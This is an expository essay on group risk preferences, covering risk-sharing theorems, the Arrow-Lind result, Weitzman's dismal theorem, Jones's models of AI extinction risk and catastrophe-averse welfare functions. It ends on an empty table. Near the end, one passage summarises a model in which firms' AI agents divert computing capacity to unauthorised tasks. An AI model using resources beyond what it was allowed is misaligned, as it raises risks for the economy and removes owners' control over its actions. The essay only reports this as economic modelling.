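According to the mutual fund theorem, if all members have HARA functions with the same slope b, they should divide every risk in fixed proportions after making fixed side payments, as if each held some cash and a stake in a single fund. The group's tolerance is then b·y + Σ aᵢ. Pratt and Zeckhauser explain in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* (1989) that such a group can rank gambles before its members agree on how to divide the proceeds, because no choice of weights would change the ranking. An AI system serving such a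 group could choose gambles without comparing members' utilities.

Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that in any group outside this HARA family, there are pairs of gambles whose ranking depends on how the members would divide them. They study groups that need everyone's consent to depart from the status quo, and call a gamble unacceptable if no division of it would satisfy every member. They show that from almost any starting point, a group outside the family will accept some lottery between two unacceptable gambles. They compare this to a couple choosing between a tennis holiday in the Bahamas and a shopping trip to Paris. Each would rather stay at home than take the other's favourite trip, but both might agree to toss a coin.

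The same thing can happen when only money is at stake. Pratt and Zeckhauser use a pair with logarithmic and exponential utility to show how the ranking comes to depend on how the money is divided. Suppose the logarithmic member has €27,200, and the exponential member has €5,700 and a CARA coefficient of 0.0001 per euro. They would refuse to throw away €100. They would also refuse to exchange their combined wealth for an even chance of €10,000 or €93,900, because no division of those totals satisfies both. But they would agree to toss a coin between these two bad options if they divided the results as follows.

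| Result | Probability | Total | Logarithmic member | CARA member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They throw away €100 | 1/2 | €32,800 | €25,600 | €7,200 |
| They gamble and lose | 1/4 | €10,000 | €11,100 | −€1,100 |
| They gamble and win | 1/4 | €93,900 | €75,900 | €18,000 |

The arrangement is worth €27,259 to the logarithmic member and €5,731 to the CARA member, so both are better off. The big gamble suits the logarithmic member, whose risk tolerance grows with wealth. The coin toss lets the pair favour that member if the gamble goes ahead and compensate the CARA member if it doesn't.

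A group that accepts the coin toss violates the expected-utility axiom about mixing gambles. This happens only when members bargain over each decision separately. An AI system that used fixed weights would maximise the expected value of a single function U(y), so it would never prefer a lottery between two gambles to the better of the two. But its ranking of the gambles would depend on the weights its designers chose.

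Pratt and Zeckhauser also examine what happens when members disagree about probabilities. The group's ranking is then independent of the weights only if every member has CARA. In that case, the group acts on a geometric mean of the members' probabilities, weighted by each member's share of the total risk tolerance and rescaled to add up to one. If the member with coefficient 1 puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% and the member with coefficient 3 puts it at 10%, the group acts as if it were 0.32%, much closer to the bolder member's figure. The impossibility result that Mongin and Pivato describe does not apply, because the members can bet against each other and the group ranks only totals. So if the most risk-tolerant members also think disasters are least likely, efficient sharing makes the group bold for both reasons.

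### When the group does not follow its members

Jouini and colleagues found that making one member more risk-tolerant doesn't always make the group more risk-tolerant. This holds even for two members with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). As one member's risk tolerance increases, the pair's risk tolerance either rises throughout or rises at first and then falls. Fleurbaey and Zuber also credit the finding to Mazzocco's *Saving, Risk Sharing, and Preferences for Risk* (2004).

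Making one member bolder can make the group more cautious in a disaster. In the example with γ = 1 and γ = 3, suppose the bolder member's γ falls to 0.5 and the members' weighted marginal utilities are still equal at €100,000 each. The group's relative risk aversion then drops from 1.15 to 0.57 at a total of €1,000,000, but rises from 2.80 to almost 3 at a total of €20,000. At the lower total, the bolder member absorbs so much of the loss that they keep only €6, which leaves the group with practically the cautious member's preferences.

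Fleurbaey and Zuber find that this cannot happen near the poverty line if everyone's utility has the same slope there. The range in which their result holds is narrower when members differ more. If €100,000 were the poverty line in this example, the result would cover average wealth between about €82,000 and €122,000, but not the disaster, in which the average is €10,000.

Groups can also react to unavoidable risks in a way that none of their members would. Most people invest less in risky assets when they face another risk they can't insure against, such as losing their job. The economist Miles Kimball showed in 1993 that people do this if they have "standard risk aversion", meaning that their absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence both fall with wealth. Absolute prudence, −u‴/u″, measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes a person save.

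Suen (2018), in *Standard Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk Sharing*, shows that a group may not have standard risk aversion even if all its members do. The group's prudence is Σ (xᵢ′)²Pᵢ, where xᵢ′ is member i's share of a small change in the group's wealth and Pᵢ is that member's prudence. The slope of the group's prudence with respect to wealth includes the variance of the slopes of the members' risk tolerance. This variance is never negative, so it can make the group's prudence rise with wealth even when no member's does. In Suen's example, one member has CARA with a coefficient of 0.1 and the other has CRRA with γ = 0.4. Together they invest 5.093 in a risky asset, but they raise this to 5.105 when they also face an uninsurable risk with equal chances of −2, 0 and +2.6. On their own, the CARA member would not change the investment in response to this risk, and the CRRA member would reduce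 it.

The change is only about 0.2%, so this matters more for the theory than for any likely decision. Suen also shows that it can't happen if each member's tolerance is increasing and the square of that tolerance is concave. If tolerance is proportional to x^φ, this condition requires φ to be no more than 0.5. CRRA functions don't meet the condition because their tolerance is proportional to x, but the mutual fund theorem still rules out the effect for a group of CRRA members who all have the same γ.

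### Risk sharing between couples

Economists' best evidence on groups comes from couples. Inkmann, Michaelides and Zhang (2026), in *Intra-Household Risk Sharing in Collective Portfolio Choice Models*, cite earlier findings that partners differ in their risk preferences in about 48% of American couples aged 50 or over and 43% of Australian couples. They also simulate the lifetime finances of a two-income couple. Compared with partners who both have a risk aversion of γ = 5, the share of wealth in stocks is 2.3% higher when the partners' values are 4 and 6, 10.0% higher for 3 and 7, and 24.7% higher for 2 and 8. The average γ is 5 in every case, but the harmonic mean for 2 and 8 is only 3.2 when both partners consume the same amount.

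Australian survey data also support the prediction that couples take more risk when they can share it. Among couples with the same average risk aversion, Inkmann and colleagues find that a one-unit larger gap between the partners goes with 1.3 percentage points more of their wealth in stocks. Their model predicts an effect of similar size for modest differences. However, this correlation can't prove that sharing is the cause.

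The model also assumes that partners keep to their agreement for life, and Inkmann and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies have rejected this assumption. Strangers would find such an agreement even harder to keep. If a disaster left the γ = 1 and γ = 3 residents with €10,000 each, the efficient division would require the less risk-averse one (γ = 1) to hand over €9,283. An AI system should therefore add up people's risk tolerances only if someone can enforce such transfers. Otherwise it would accept gambles that depend on transfers nobody will make.

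## When a loss hits everyone at once

Transfers work only if some people can afford to cover other people's losses. If a dam failure costs every resident of a valley €90,000 and they all have the same wealth and utility function, nobody can compensate anyone else. Having more residents then gives no protection, although a well-known argument in public economics implies that a large public should hardly care about risk.

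### Why a large public might ignore risk

In 1970, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government should value an investment with uncertain returns by its expected net benefit alone, because taxpayers divide the risk between them. Suppose n people with absolute risk aversion a take equal shares of a project whose total return has variance V. Each share has variance V/n², so each person's risk premium is about aV/(2n²). The total premium is about aV/(2n), which approaches zero as n grows. This is another case of risk tolerances adding up. ATAP's *Step 11*, Australian guidance on transport projects, similarly concludes that analysts can ignore the remaining risk in most cases once they have corrected their forecasts for optimism.

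Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, give a short proof that doesn't assume identical taxpayers. If x is a person's income without the project and r is their share of the return, the project changes their expected utility by E[r·u′(x + θr)], where θ lies between 0 and 1. If we multiply this by the population n and let n grow, r shrinks to zero while nr approaches a random amount R, so the expression approaches E[R·u′(x)]. If R is independent of x, this equals E[R]·E[u′(x)], which is positive exactly when the expected return is positive.

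The proof assumes that each person's share becomes negligible and that the return is unrelated to people's other income. Foldes and Rees think both conditions hold only in very restricted circumstances. Shares don't shrink when the project is a public good, when it has to grow with the population (as an electricity grid does), or when its costs fall on a small group. A dam failure that hits everyone is like a public good with the sign reversed, since each additional resident adds another €90,000 to the loss. Taxes can also violate the independence condition. If the government pays out the return by cutting income tax, people with high incomes receive more of it, so their gain depends on their income even if the project's return doesn't.

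Magill (1984), in *On the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, calculates what happens when returns and incomes move together. As the population grows, the premium for the project's own variance disappears, but the premium for its covariance with incomes remains. If people have CARA and everything is normally distributed, the project's value approaches

E[z] − the average of aᵢ·Cov(yᵢ, z),

where z is the total return and yᵢ is person i's income.

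Suppose the valley's million residents have a = 0.00002 per euro and incomes with a standard deviation of €10,000. They build a power plant whose return has a standard deviation of €1 million and a correlation of 0.5 with each resident's income. Across the whole valley, the risk premium is €10 for the plant's own variance and €100,000 for its covariance with incomes. If the correlation were −0.5, the plant would be worth €100,000 more than its expected return, because it would tend to pay more when residents were poorer. For the same reason, a risk-neutral AI system would undervalue a flood barrier that protects everyone.

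Magill also gives an example in which the project is people's only source of income and their utility is logarithmic. Each person's share, however small, is then their whole income. If the logarithm of the return is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the public values the project at only 61% of its expected return, no matter how many people share it. Spreading a risk across many people therefore makes it negligible only if each share is small compared with the rest of a person's wealth, which isn't true of a catastrophe that threatens the whole economy.

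### Independent and common shocks

Suppose each member of a group has CARA coefficient a and faces a shock with variance s². If the shocks are independent and the members share them equally, each person bears the average shock, which has variance s²/n, so the premium per person is a·s²/(2n). If one shock hits everyone, sharing changes nothing and the premium per person stays at a·s²/2. If each pair of shocks has correlation ρ, the premium per person is (a·s²/2)·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

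The table uses a = 0.00002 and a standard deviation of €10,000.

| Group size | Independent shocks | Correlation of 0.1 | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| 100 | €10 | €109 | €1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | €0.001 | €100 | €1,000 |

A hundred people would together pay €1,000 to remove independent shocks and €100,000 to remove one shared by everyone. Even if the correlation between their shocks were only 0.1, each person would pay more than €100 to remove them, however large the group.

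Arrow and Lind's result comes from spreading one risk over many people. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes them as insisting that pooling many risks is not the reason for it. In the group of 100, pooling everyone's independent shocks leaves a total premium of €1,000, as much as one person would pay alone. Spreading just one of those shocks over all 100 people reduces the total premium to €10.

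### Weitzman's dismal theorem

As in the reservoir example, the variance formula understates the cost of very large losses under CRRA. The next table shows how much each euro of a loss counts on average, compared with a euro gained or lost at present wealth.

| Share of wealth lost | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 10 | 55 |
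| 99% | 4.7 | 100 | 5,050 |

These numbers grow without limit as the loss approaches 100%. But for a CARA resident with €100,000 and a coefficient of 0.00002, the number for losing everything is only 3.2.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that this feature of CRRA can make an expected-utility calculation break down. He asked how much present consumption a typical person would give up for one more unit of consumption, guaranteed, in the distant future. The answer is proportional to expected marginal utility, E[C^(−γ)], where C is future consumption. If ln C is normally distributed with a known mean μ and variance s², this expectation is finite:

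E[C^(−γ)] = exp(−γμ + ½γ²s²).

But people don't know s and have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the values that s might have turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has much fatter tails. Expected marginal utility is then infinite for any γ above zero and any finite amount of data, a result known as the "dismal theorem".

It holds because marginal utility rises faster than the probabilities fall. Under a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, a fall in consumption by a factor of 10¹¹ is still about 39% as likely as a fall by a factor of 10¹⁰. But with γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth a hundred times as much after the larger fall. Each further step into the tail therefore adds more to the expectation than the step before. Under a normal distribution, the probabilities would eventually fall fast enough to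 keep the expectation finite.

If γ is above 1, expected utility is also minus infinity. An AI system that maximised expected utility could not choose between two policies that both left such a tail, because both would score minus infinity. In Harsanyi's weighted sum, a single resident with γ above 1 can bring the whole valley's total to minus infinity, however small that resident's weight, as long as nobody else's expected utility is plus infinity.

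Most replies to the theorem concern the utility function. Rheinberger and Treich (2016) note in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* that the debate has centred on the limitations of constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). Nordhaus (2010) stresses that the theorem applies only when fat tails combine with strong risk aversion. The risk aversion that matters is at consumption close to zero, where any extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable. Pindyck (2011) argues that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense and that the infinite result disappears once marginal utility is capped. Millner (2013) proposes a different welfare framework that, according to Rheinberger and Treich, reduces the contribution of catastrophes.

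Weitzman also avoids the infinity, by putting a finite value on survival. This value resembles the "value of a statistical life" that governments use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death, but it applies to the survival of civilisation or the natural world.

A limit makes the calculation possible, but the result can depend heavily on where the limit is. Suppose γ = 2, marginal utility is 1 at present consumption, and there is a one-in-a-million chance of near-total collapse. If marginal utility stops rising once consumption falls to 1% of its present level, the risk of collapse adds 0.01 to expected marginal utility. If it stops rising at 0.1%, the risk adds 1. The replies refute the claim that expected loss must be infinite, but they don't refute Weitzman's more modest warning that when tails are fat, an analyst can't cut them off at a convenient point and assume that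 the rest is negligible.

### How much extinction risk could growth justify?

The economist Charles Jones puts a finite value on survival from the start. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI technology that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year of use. Society has to decide how long to use it. Being dead has a utility of zero, and being alive has a utility of

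u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1.

The constant ū makes a year of life worth six times a year's consumption today, in line with American figures of about $250,000 and $40,000. This ratio rises as people grow richer, and society should stop when it reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the annual risk.

| γ | Years of use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
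| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would improve life by only a sixth. Logarithmic utility has no such ceiling. Higher risk aversion makes society more cautious in Jones's model because it reduces the value of the gains. The loss from extinction stays the same, since Jones sets the value of life separately. In Weitzman's model, a higher γ makes the loss itself worse.

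Jones says that the annual risks are made up for illustration, but the result depends heavily on them. At 2% a year, society shouldn't use the technology at all for any of these values of γ. People with different incomes would also disagree about which risks to accept. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and that person would accept the 2% risk.

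In a second model, society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking if AI raises annual growth from 2% to 10%, if it immediately makes consumption infinite, or if it raises growth to 10% and halves the ordinary death rate.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
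| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Longer lives justify so much more risk because the ceiling on utility limits the gains from extra consumption but not from extra years of life. Placing more weight on the future can therefore lower or raise the acceptable risk. For γ = 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that a lower discount rate reduces it from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they halve.

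Jones gives everyone the same γ, but the first model also works for a mixed group. Suppose half the population has γ = 1 and the other, more cautious half has γ = 3, with equal utility and equal marginal utility at present consumption. Maximising the sum of their utilities means using AI for 6.1 years, at a total extinction risk of 5.9%. That is much closer to the 2% the cautious half prefers than to the 33% the bold half prefers, because growth soon adds very little to the cautious half's utility, while using AI still risks everyone's life.

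This changes if AI can make consumption infinite. The half with γ = 1 would then have infinite utility, so the sum would favour taking any risk short of certain extinction. Even one person with logarithmic utility would be enough. In a weighted sum, a single member can dominate the group's attitude to extreme gains if their utility has no upper limit, and to extreme losses if it has no lower limit.

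### How much to spend on prevention

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

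The answer also depends on the size of the risk and how much of it spending can eliminate. In Jones's main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending could eliminate up to half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount falls to 8.3% of GDP. If spending could eliminate only a fifth of the risk, the best amount falls to 5.9%.

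None of these figures includes any value for future generations. Adding one future generation the size of the present population raises the main estimate to 29.5%.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations. But in 33.1% of them the best amount was zero, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, an initial risk of 0.1% would be too small to justify any spending. The case for a large budget therefore depends on both the size of the danger and evidence that safety spending works.

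Little of this case depends on aversion to catastrophe. Jones uses γ = 2, which affects how much giving up consumption hurts, but the large numbers come mainly from multiplying a probability by the value of every life at risk. In both papers, Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider the first worse, which would justify more caution.

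### Counting everyone who would be harmed

A decision-maker can also take too much risk simply by leaving out other people's losses. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows this with two risk-neutral players who race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. Success brings a prize of V, which goes entirely to the winner in the simplest version. Failure costs each player D, whichever of them deployed the system. The players' expected payoffs are

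Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected cost of ruin is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect that choice. Each player prefers to lead once V exceeds I/π, however large D is. A player who insisted on a positive expected payoff would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/π. A planner who added up both players' payoffs would count the cost of ruin twice and wait until V exceeded (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

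Suppose deployment costs 1, succeeds with a probability of 90% and would cost each player 100 if it failed.

| Decision rule | Smallest prize that justifies deployment |
|---|---|
| Deploy before the rival does | 1.1 |
| Require a positive payoff for oneself | 12.2 |
| Require a positive total payoff for both | 23.3 |

The planner is as risk-neutral as the players. It demands a larger prize because it counts both players' losses, and if n people each stood to lose D, it would count n losses. Making the players more risk-averse wouldn't necessarily help, because if failure kills both of them, the utility of that outcome cancels just as D does.

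The cancellation depends on the rival deploying if the player doesn't. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, it would avoid the danger, and the size of D would matter again. This is why Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence, where a state can preserve the peace by refraining from a first strike. Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the decision to start racing, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

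Within the race, a larger catastrophe can even encourage deployment, because a player who believes its own system is safer than its rival's gains an extra D·(π_self − π_rival) by going first. Tan considers two remedies. Splitting the prize equally would remove the reason to lead. Penalizing the leader 2D if deployment fails would make the leader's threshold equal to the planner's. Tan expects such penalties to work best for smaller disasters, because nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral.

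Investors can make the same counting error. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, which raises the probability of a loss for the whole economy. Investors account for what they would lose, but each treats the probability of the loss as fixed and ignores how their own investment adds to it. In the one-sector version, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity can therefore make people better off. With two sectors, an increase can help instead, because more AI capacity in one sector can raise prices in the other enough to draw that sector's AI agents back to useful work.

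## Group utilities that depend on how losses are spread

A planner who wants a thousand people dying together to count differently from a thousand people dying separately needs a group utility function that is not a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Intuitions conflict about whether a group should share the same fate, as two examples in Rheinberger and Treich show. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one. Each person's risk is the same however they divide themselves among the planes. But if they all take the same plane, it is very unlikely that some of them will survive to mourn the others. By contrast, the American President and Vice President travel separately so that one crash can't kill them both.

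### Multiplying utilities

Kirkwood (1972), in *Decision Analysis Incorporating Preferences of Groups*, studied planners whose utility depends on the utilities of the people they affect. Suppose that when only one person's outcome is uncertain, the planner ranks gambles as that person does, however well off the others are. The planner's utility must then be linear in each person's utility when the others' utilities stay fixed. For two people, this leaves only functions of the form

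U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + m·u₁u₂,

apart from an added constant. Decision analysts call such functions multilinear. The interaction term m·u₁u₂ is what distinguishes them from a weighted sum.

For larger groups, Kirkwood adds the condition that trade-offs between any two people don't depend on how well off the rest are. The planner must then use either a weighted sum or the multiplicative function

1 + K·U = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂)…(1 + Kkₙuₙ),

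in which the single constant K governs every interaction. With two people, m = K·k₁k₂. Ralph Keeney, who supervised this work, and Kirkwood published theorems of this kind in *Group Decision Making Using Cardinal Social Welfare Functions* (1975).

Eliashberg and Winkler suggest a test for the sign of K. If every utility, including the group's, runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, then k₁ + k₂ + m = 1. A coin toss that gives both members their best outcome or both their worst has an expected group utility of 0.5. If the toss instead decides which member gets the best outcome and which gets the worst, the expected group utility is (k₁ + k₂)/2, or (1 − m)/2. A planner therefore prefers shared fates if the interaction term m is positive and separate fates if it is negative. With both weights at 0.2, m is 0.6 and the lottery with separate fates has an expected utility of only 0.2.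 With both at 0.7, m is −0.4 and the expected utility is 0.7.

Each member has an even chance of the best outcome in both lotteries, so Harsanyi's premises make K zero if members care only about their own outcomes. Kirkwood's conditions allow other values because they require the planner to follow a person's preferences only when nobody else faces risk.

Eliashberg and Winkler avoid the conflict by keeping the weighted sum, the only rule that guarantees efficient decisions, and applying it to members who care about one another's payoffs. Schelling's family is an example, since its members care about one another's survival. If both members of a two-person group have the same multilinear utility function, the group has it too.

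### A taste for equal outcomes

In Eliashberg and Winkler's main example of a multilinear group, two members have the same CARA function, u(x) = 1 − e^(−cx), where x is a payoff measured from the worst outcome. If their weights are also equal, they split any total payoff y in half. With z = e^(−cy/2), the group's utility is

U(y) = 1 − (1 + m)z + mz²,

and differentiating twice gives

R(y) = (c/2) · (1 + m − 4mz)/(1 + m − 2mz).

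Without the interaction term, R is c/2, as it was when risk tolerances added up. Eliashberg and Winkler show that a positive interaction term makes the group less risk-averse than this at every payoff. In the formula, R also rises with the payoff, because z shrinks as y grows. At a payoff of zero, R is (c/2)(1 − 3m)/(1 − m), which is negative whenever m exceeds one third. With weights of 0.2 and an interaction of 0.6, R(0) = −c.

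The table gives the group's R as a multiple of c for two residents with c = 0.00002 per euro.

| Total payoff | m = 0.6 | m = 0 | m = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| €50,000 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| €100,000 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| €250,000 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A preference for equal outcomes therefore makes this group least cautious at the low outcomes a disaster would produce. Suppose the pair can choose between €25,000 for certain and an even chance of €50,000 or nothing. With m = 0.6, the gamble has an expected group utility of 0.125, against 0.118 for the sure amount, so the group gambles. If each member cares only about their own half, both prefer the sure amount, which has an expected utility of 0.221 for each, against 0.197 for the gamble. If each member's own preferences follow the multilinear function, both want the gamble, and the group's choice overrides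 neither of them.

Eliashberg and Winkler suggest that people may take more risk together when they know the results will be fairly equal. That can't explain this example, because the members split the total equally with or without the interaction term. The cause is the product u₁u₂. When both members are near their worst outcome, an improvement for one makes an improvement for the other more valuable, so the first few euros they both receive are worth less to the group than the next few.

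A negative interaction term has the opposite effect, making the group more cautious than the additive one, and most cautious when outcomes are worst. The group has decreasing absolute risk aversion (DARA) even though both members have the same constant coefficient of risk aversion, which could not happen with a weighted sum.

The interaction term also affects how a group divides its payoff when the weights differ. With weights of 0.3 and 0.1 and an interaction of 0.6, the favoured member receives a side payment of about €6,300, compared with about €27,500 in an additive group with weights in the same ratio. If the members' risk aversion also differs and the term is positive, they split part of every extra euro equally and divide the rest according to risk aversion.

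### A concave function of total utility

A planner can also keep Harsanyi's sum and apply a concave function φ to the result. Let V(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(x) be the weighted sum when everyone experiences the common outcome x, and let W = φ(V). Then W′ = φ′V′ and W″ = φ″V′² + φ′V″, which gives

−W″/W′ = R(x) + A(V)·V′(x), where A = −φ″/φ′.

R(x) is still an average of the members' coefficients. The added term is the curvature of φ multiplied by V′, the rise in total utility when everyone becomes one euro richer. V′ increases as people become worse off, so the extra caution is greatest in a disaster unless A falls fast enough to offset that increase.

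Suppose that every resident in the reservoir example has logarithmic utility, that V is their average utility, and that φ(V) = −e^(−2V). Then A is 2 and V′ is 1 divided by wealth, so the group's relative risk aversion is 3, although every resident's is 1. The higher water level is equivalent to a sure gain of €767 for each resident, but to a sure loss of €3,744 under the group function. A system with this group function would keep the water low even if all million residents wanted it raised.

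If φ applies to total instead of average utility, the extra caution grows with the population. The function φ(V) = −e^(−0.000002V) also gives a valley of one million people a relative risk aversion of 3, but it would give a valley of two million identical people a relative risk aversion of 5. Merging two valleys could therefore change the decision about a dam without changing any resident's prospects.

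In return, the planner gets catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich call one distribution of deaths more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths and the expected value of every concave function of that number is no higher under the first than under the second. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less catastrophic distribution. Because the definition depends on the whole distribution, a smaller worst case is not enough to make a distribution less catastrophic.

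In Rheinberger and Treich's model, a planner can pay to limit the damage from a risk. A catastrophe-averse planner spends more than one who adds up utilities. But when the risk itself becomes more catastrophic, the catastrophe-averse planner may raise or lower spending, depending on the third derivative of φ.

### Equal chances or equal outcomes

Many people who reject the plain sum do so because it ignores how utility is distributed. Fleurbaey (2009) explains in *Assessing risky social situations* that Harsanyi's theorem then forces a choice between two kinds of egalitarianism. Ex ante egalitarians apply a concave function to each person's expected utility and add up the results, Σ φ(E[uᵢ]). This satisfies the Pareto principle, but the group's choices no longer follow expected utility theory. Ex post egalitarians apply the function to the utility each person ends up with and maximise the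 expected value of Σ φ(uᵢ), which keeps expected utility theory for the group at the expense of the Pareto principle.

The economist Peter Diamond made the case for equal chances in 1967. A planner with one indivisible prize can give it to Ann or toss a coin between Ann and Bob. The sum of expected utilities is the same, but Diamond argued that the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Ex post egalitarians are indifferent, since one person ends up with the prize either way. Fleurbaey replies that if a fair chance matters, the utilities should already include it. Diamond's view also has a consistency problem, because once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, a planner who wants equal chances seems to have a reason to toss it again. Defenders answer that Bob has already had his chance.

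Fleurbaey's own objection to ex ante egalitarianism is more damaging. Suppose that climate change will help the high latitudes and harm the low ones, or the reverse, and nobody knows which. Without climate change, the two regions have a utility of 4 each. With it, one will have 9 and the other 0, with equal chances, and φ is the square root. Each region's expected utility rises to 4.5, so an ex ante egalitarian planner welcomes the change. But whichever region gains, the same planner will judge the result to be worse than the present, because √9 + √0 is 3 and √4 + √4 is 4.

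Ex post egalitarianism fails in the reservoir example. If all residents have the same utility function and always share the same outcome, transforming each person's utility has the same effect as transforming the average, so the planner can again refuse a gamble that everyone wants. Fleurbaey asks how a concern about inequality could justify refusing a gamble that cannot create inequality.

To avoid both problems, Fleurbaey imposes three conditions. The planner must not favour an option that turns out worse in every possible state of the world. The planner must follow unanimous preferences between gambles when everyone is sure to end up equally well off, and must also follow unanimous preferences when there is no risk. Fleurbaey proves that the planner then has to maximise the expected value of the "equally distributed equivalent", the level of utility that, if everyone had it, would be just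 as good as the actual distribution.

With the square root, the equally distributed equivalent is the square of the average square root of people's utilities. Climate change reduces this equivalent from 4 to 2.25, so the planner opposes climate change. In the valley, the residents all have the same utility and the equivalent equals it, so the planner raises the water whenever they all want it raised.

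Rheinberger and Treich compare several rules with an example based on Diamond's. Two people's lives depend on a coin toss. Being alive has a utility of 1, and being dead has a utility of 0. The table shows each rule's score. The concave function is the square root, and the multiplicative function uses K = −0.5 and weights of 1 for both people. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Rule | Both live or both die | The toss decides who dies | The same person always dies |
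|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante egalitarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ex post egalitarian (sum of roots) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Root of total utility | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplicative | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Equally distributed equivalent | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A planner can give priority to the worst off without being catastrophe-averse. Both ordinary kinds of egalitarian are indifferent between the first two cases, and Fleurbaey's planner prefers the one in which both people may die. Only the root of total utility and the multiplicative function with a negative K rank that case as worse, and both rank a fair toss equally with certain death for the same person.

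Fleurbaey accepts this result. On his view, people want to avoid widespread catastrophes because they worry that a disaster for one generation could prevent later generations from existing. A planner who counts future people as members of the group has already included that harm. This reply works for extinction, but only if the group's utility function includes everyone whose existence is at stake.

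A harder problem is that decisions can depend on people they don't affect. Suppose Ann can keep a utility of 4 or take an even chance of 9 and 0. If Bob's utility is 0, Fleurbaey's rule with the square root scores the gamble at 1.13 and the sure option at 1, so Ann should gamble. If Bob's utility is 4, the gamble scores 3.63 and the sure option 4, so she should not. Fleurbaey acknowledges that deciding what to do for future generations would then require considering how well past ones lived. The multiplicative function avoids this problem because a person whose utility is already fixed contributes the same factor to every option.

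### Equal risks and larger disasters

Equalising people's risks of death can make a catastrophe more likely, as Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose two people face independent risks of 15% and 5%, and a planner can make this fairer by changing both risks to 10%. The expected number of deaths stays at 0.2, but the actual number becomes more variable. The chance that both people die rises from 0.75% to 1%, and the chance that neither dies rises from 80.75% to 81%.

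The same thing happens whenever a planner moves a risk δ from the person with the higher probability p₁ to the person with the lower probability p₂ without reversing their order. The chance that both die increases by δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ), which is positive. If f(d) is the planner's utility when d people die, expected utility changes by this amount multiplied by

f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2).

Equality raises the planner's expected utility only if this expression is positive, which means the second death must be less bad than the first. A planner who evaluates only the number of deaths must therefore be risk-seeking to favour equal risks. Most surveys find this attitude among the public.

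The conflict is less absolute if the planner also cares directly about each person's risk. Keeney and Robert Winkler modeled this in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985), which includes the fairness of the process, the fairness of the resulting deaths and the number of deaths. The planner then has to decide how much extra risk of catastrophe to accept for a fairer process. Different requirements of fairness can also conflict with each other. In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984), Fishburn examined six equity axioms for a society of two and identified which of them are compatible.

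Keeney assumed that individual risks are independent, but the risks people face from a flood or dam failure rarely are. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) drop this assumption in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. They prove that for two people with fixed individual risks, a higher correlation always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic. When a policy changes both the individual risks and their correlation, the distribution can become more or less catastrophic.

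| | Individual risks | Correlation | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|
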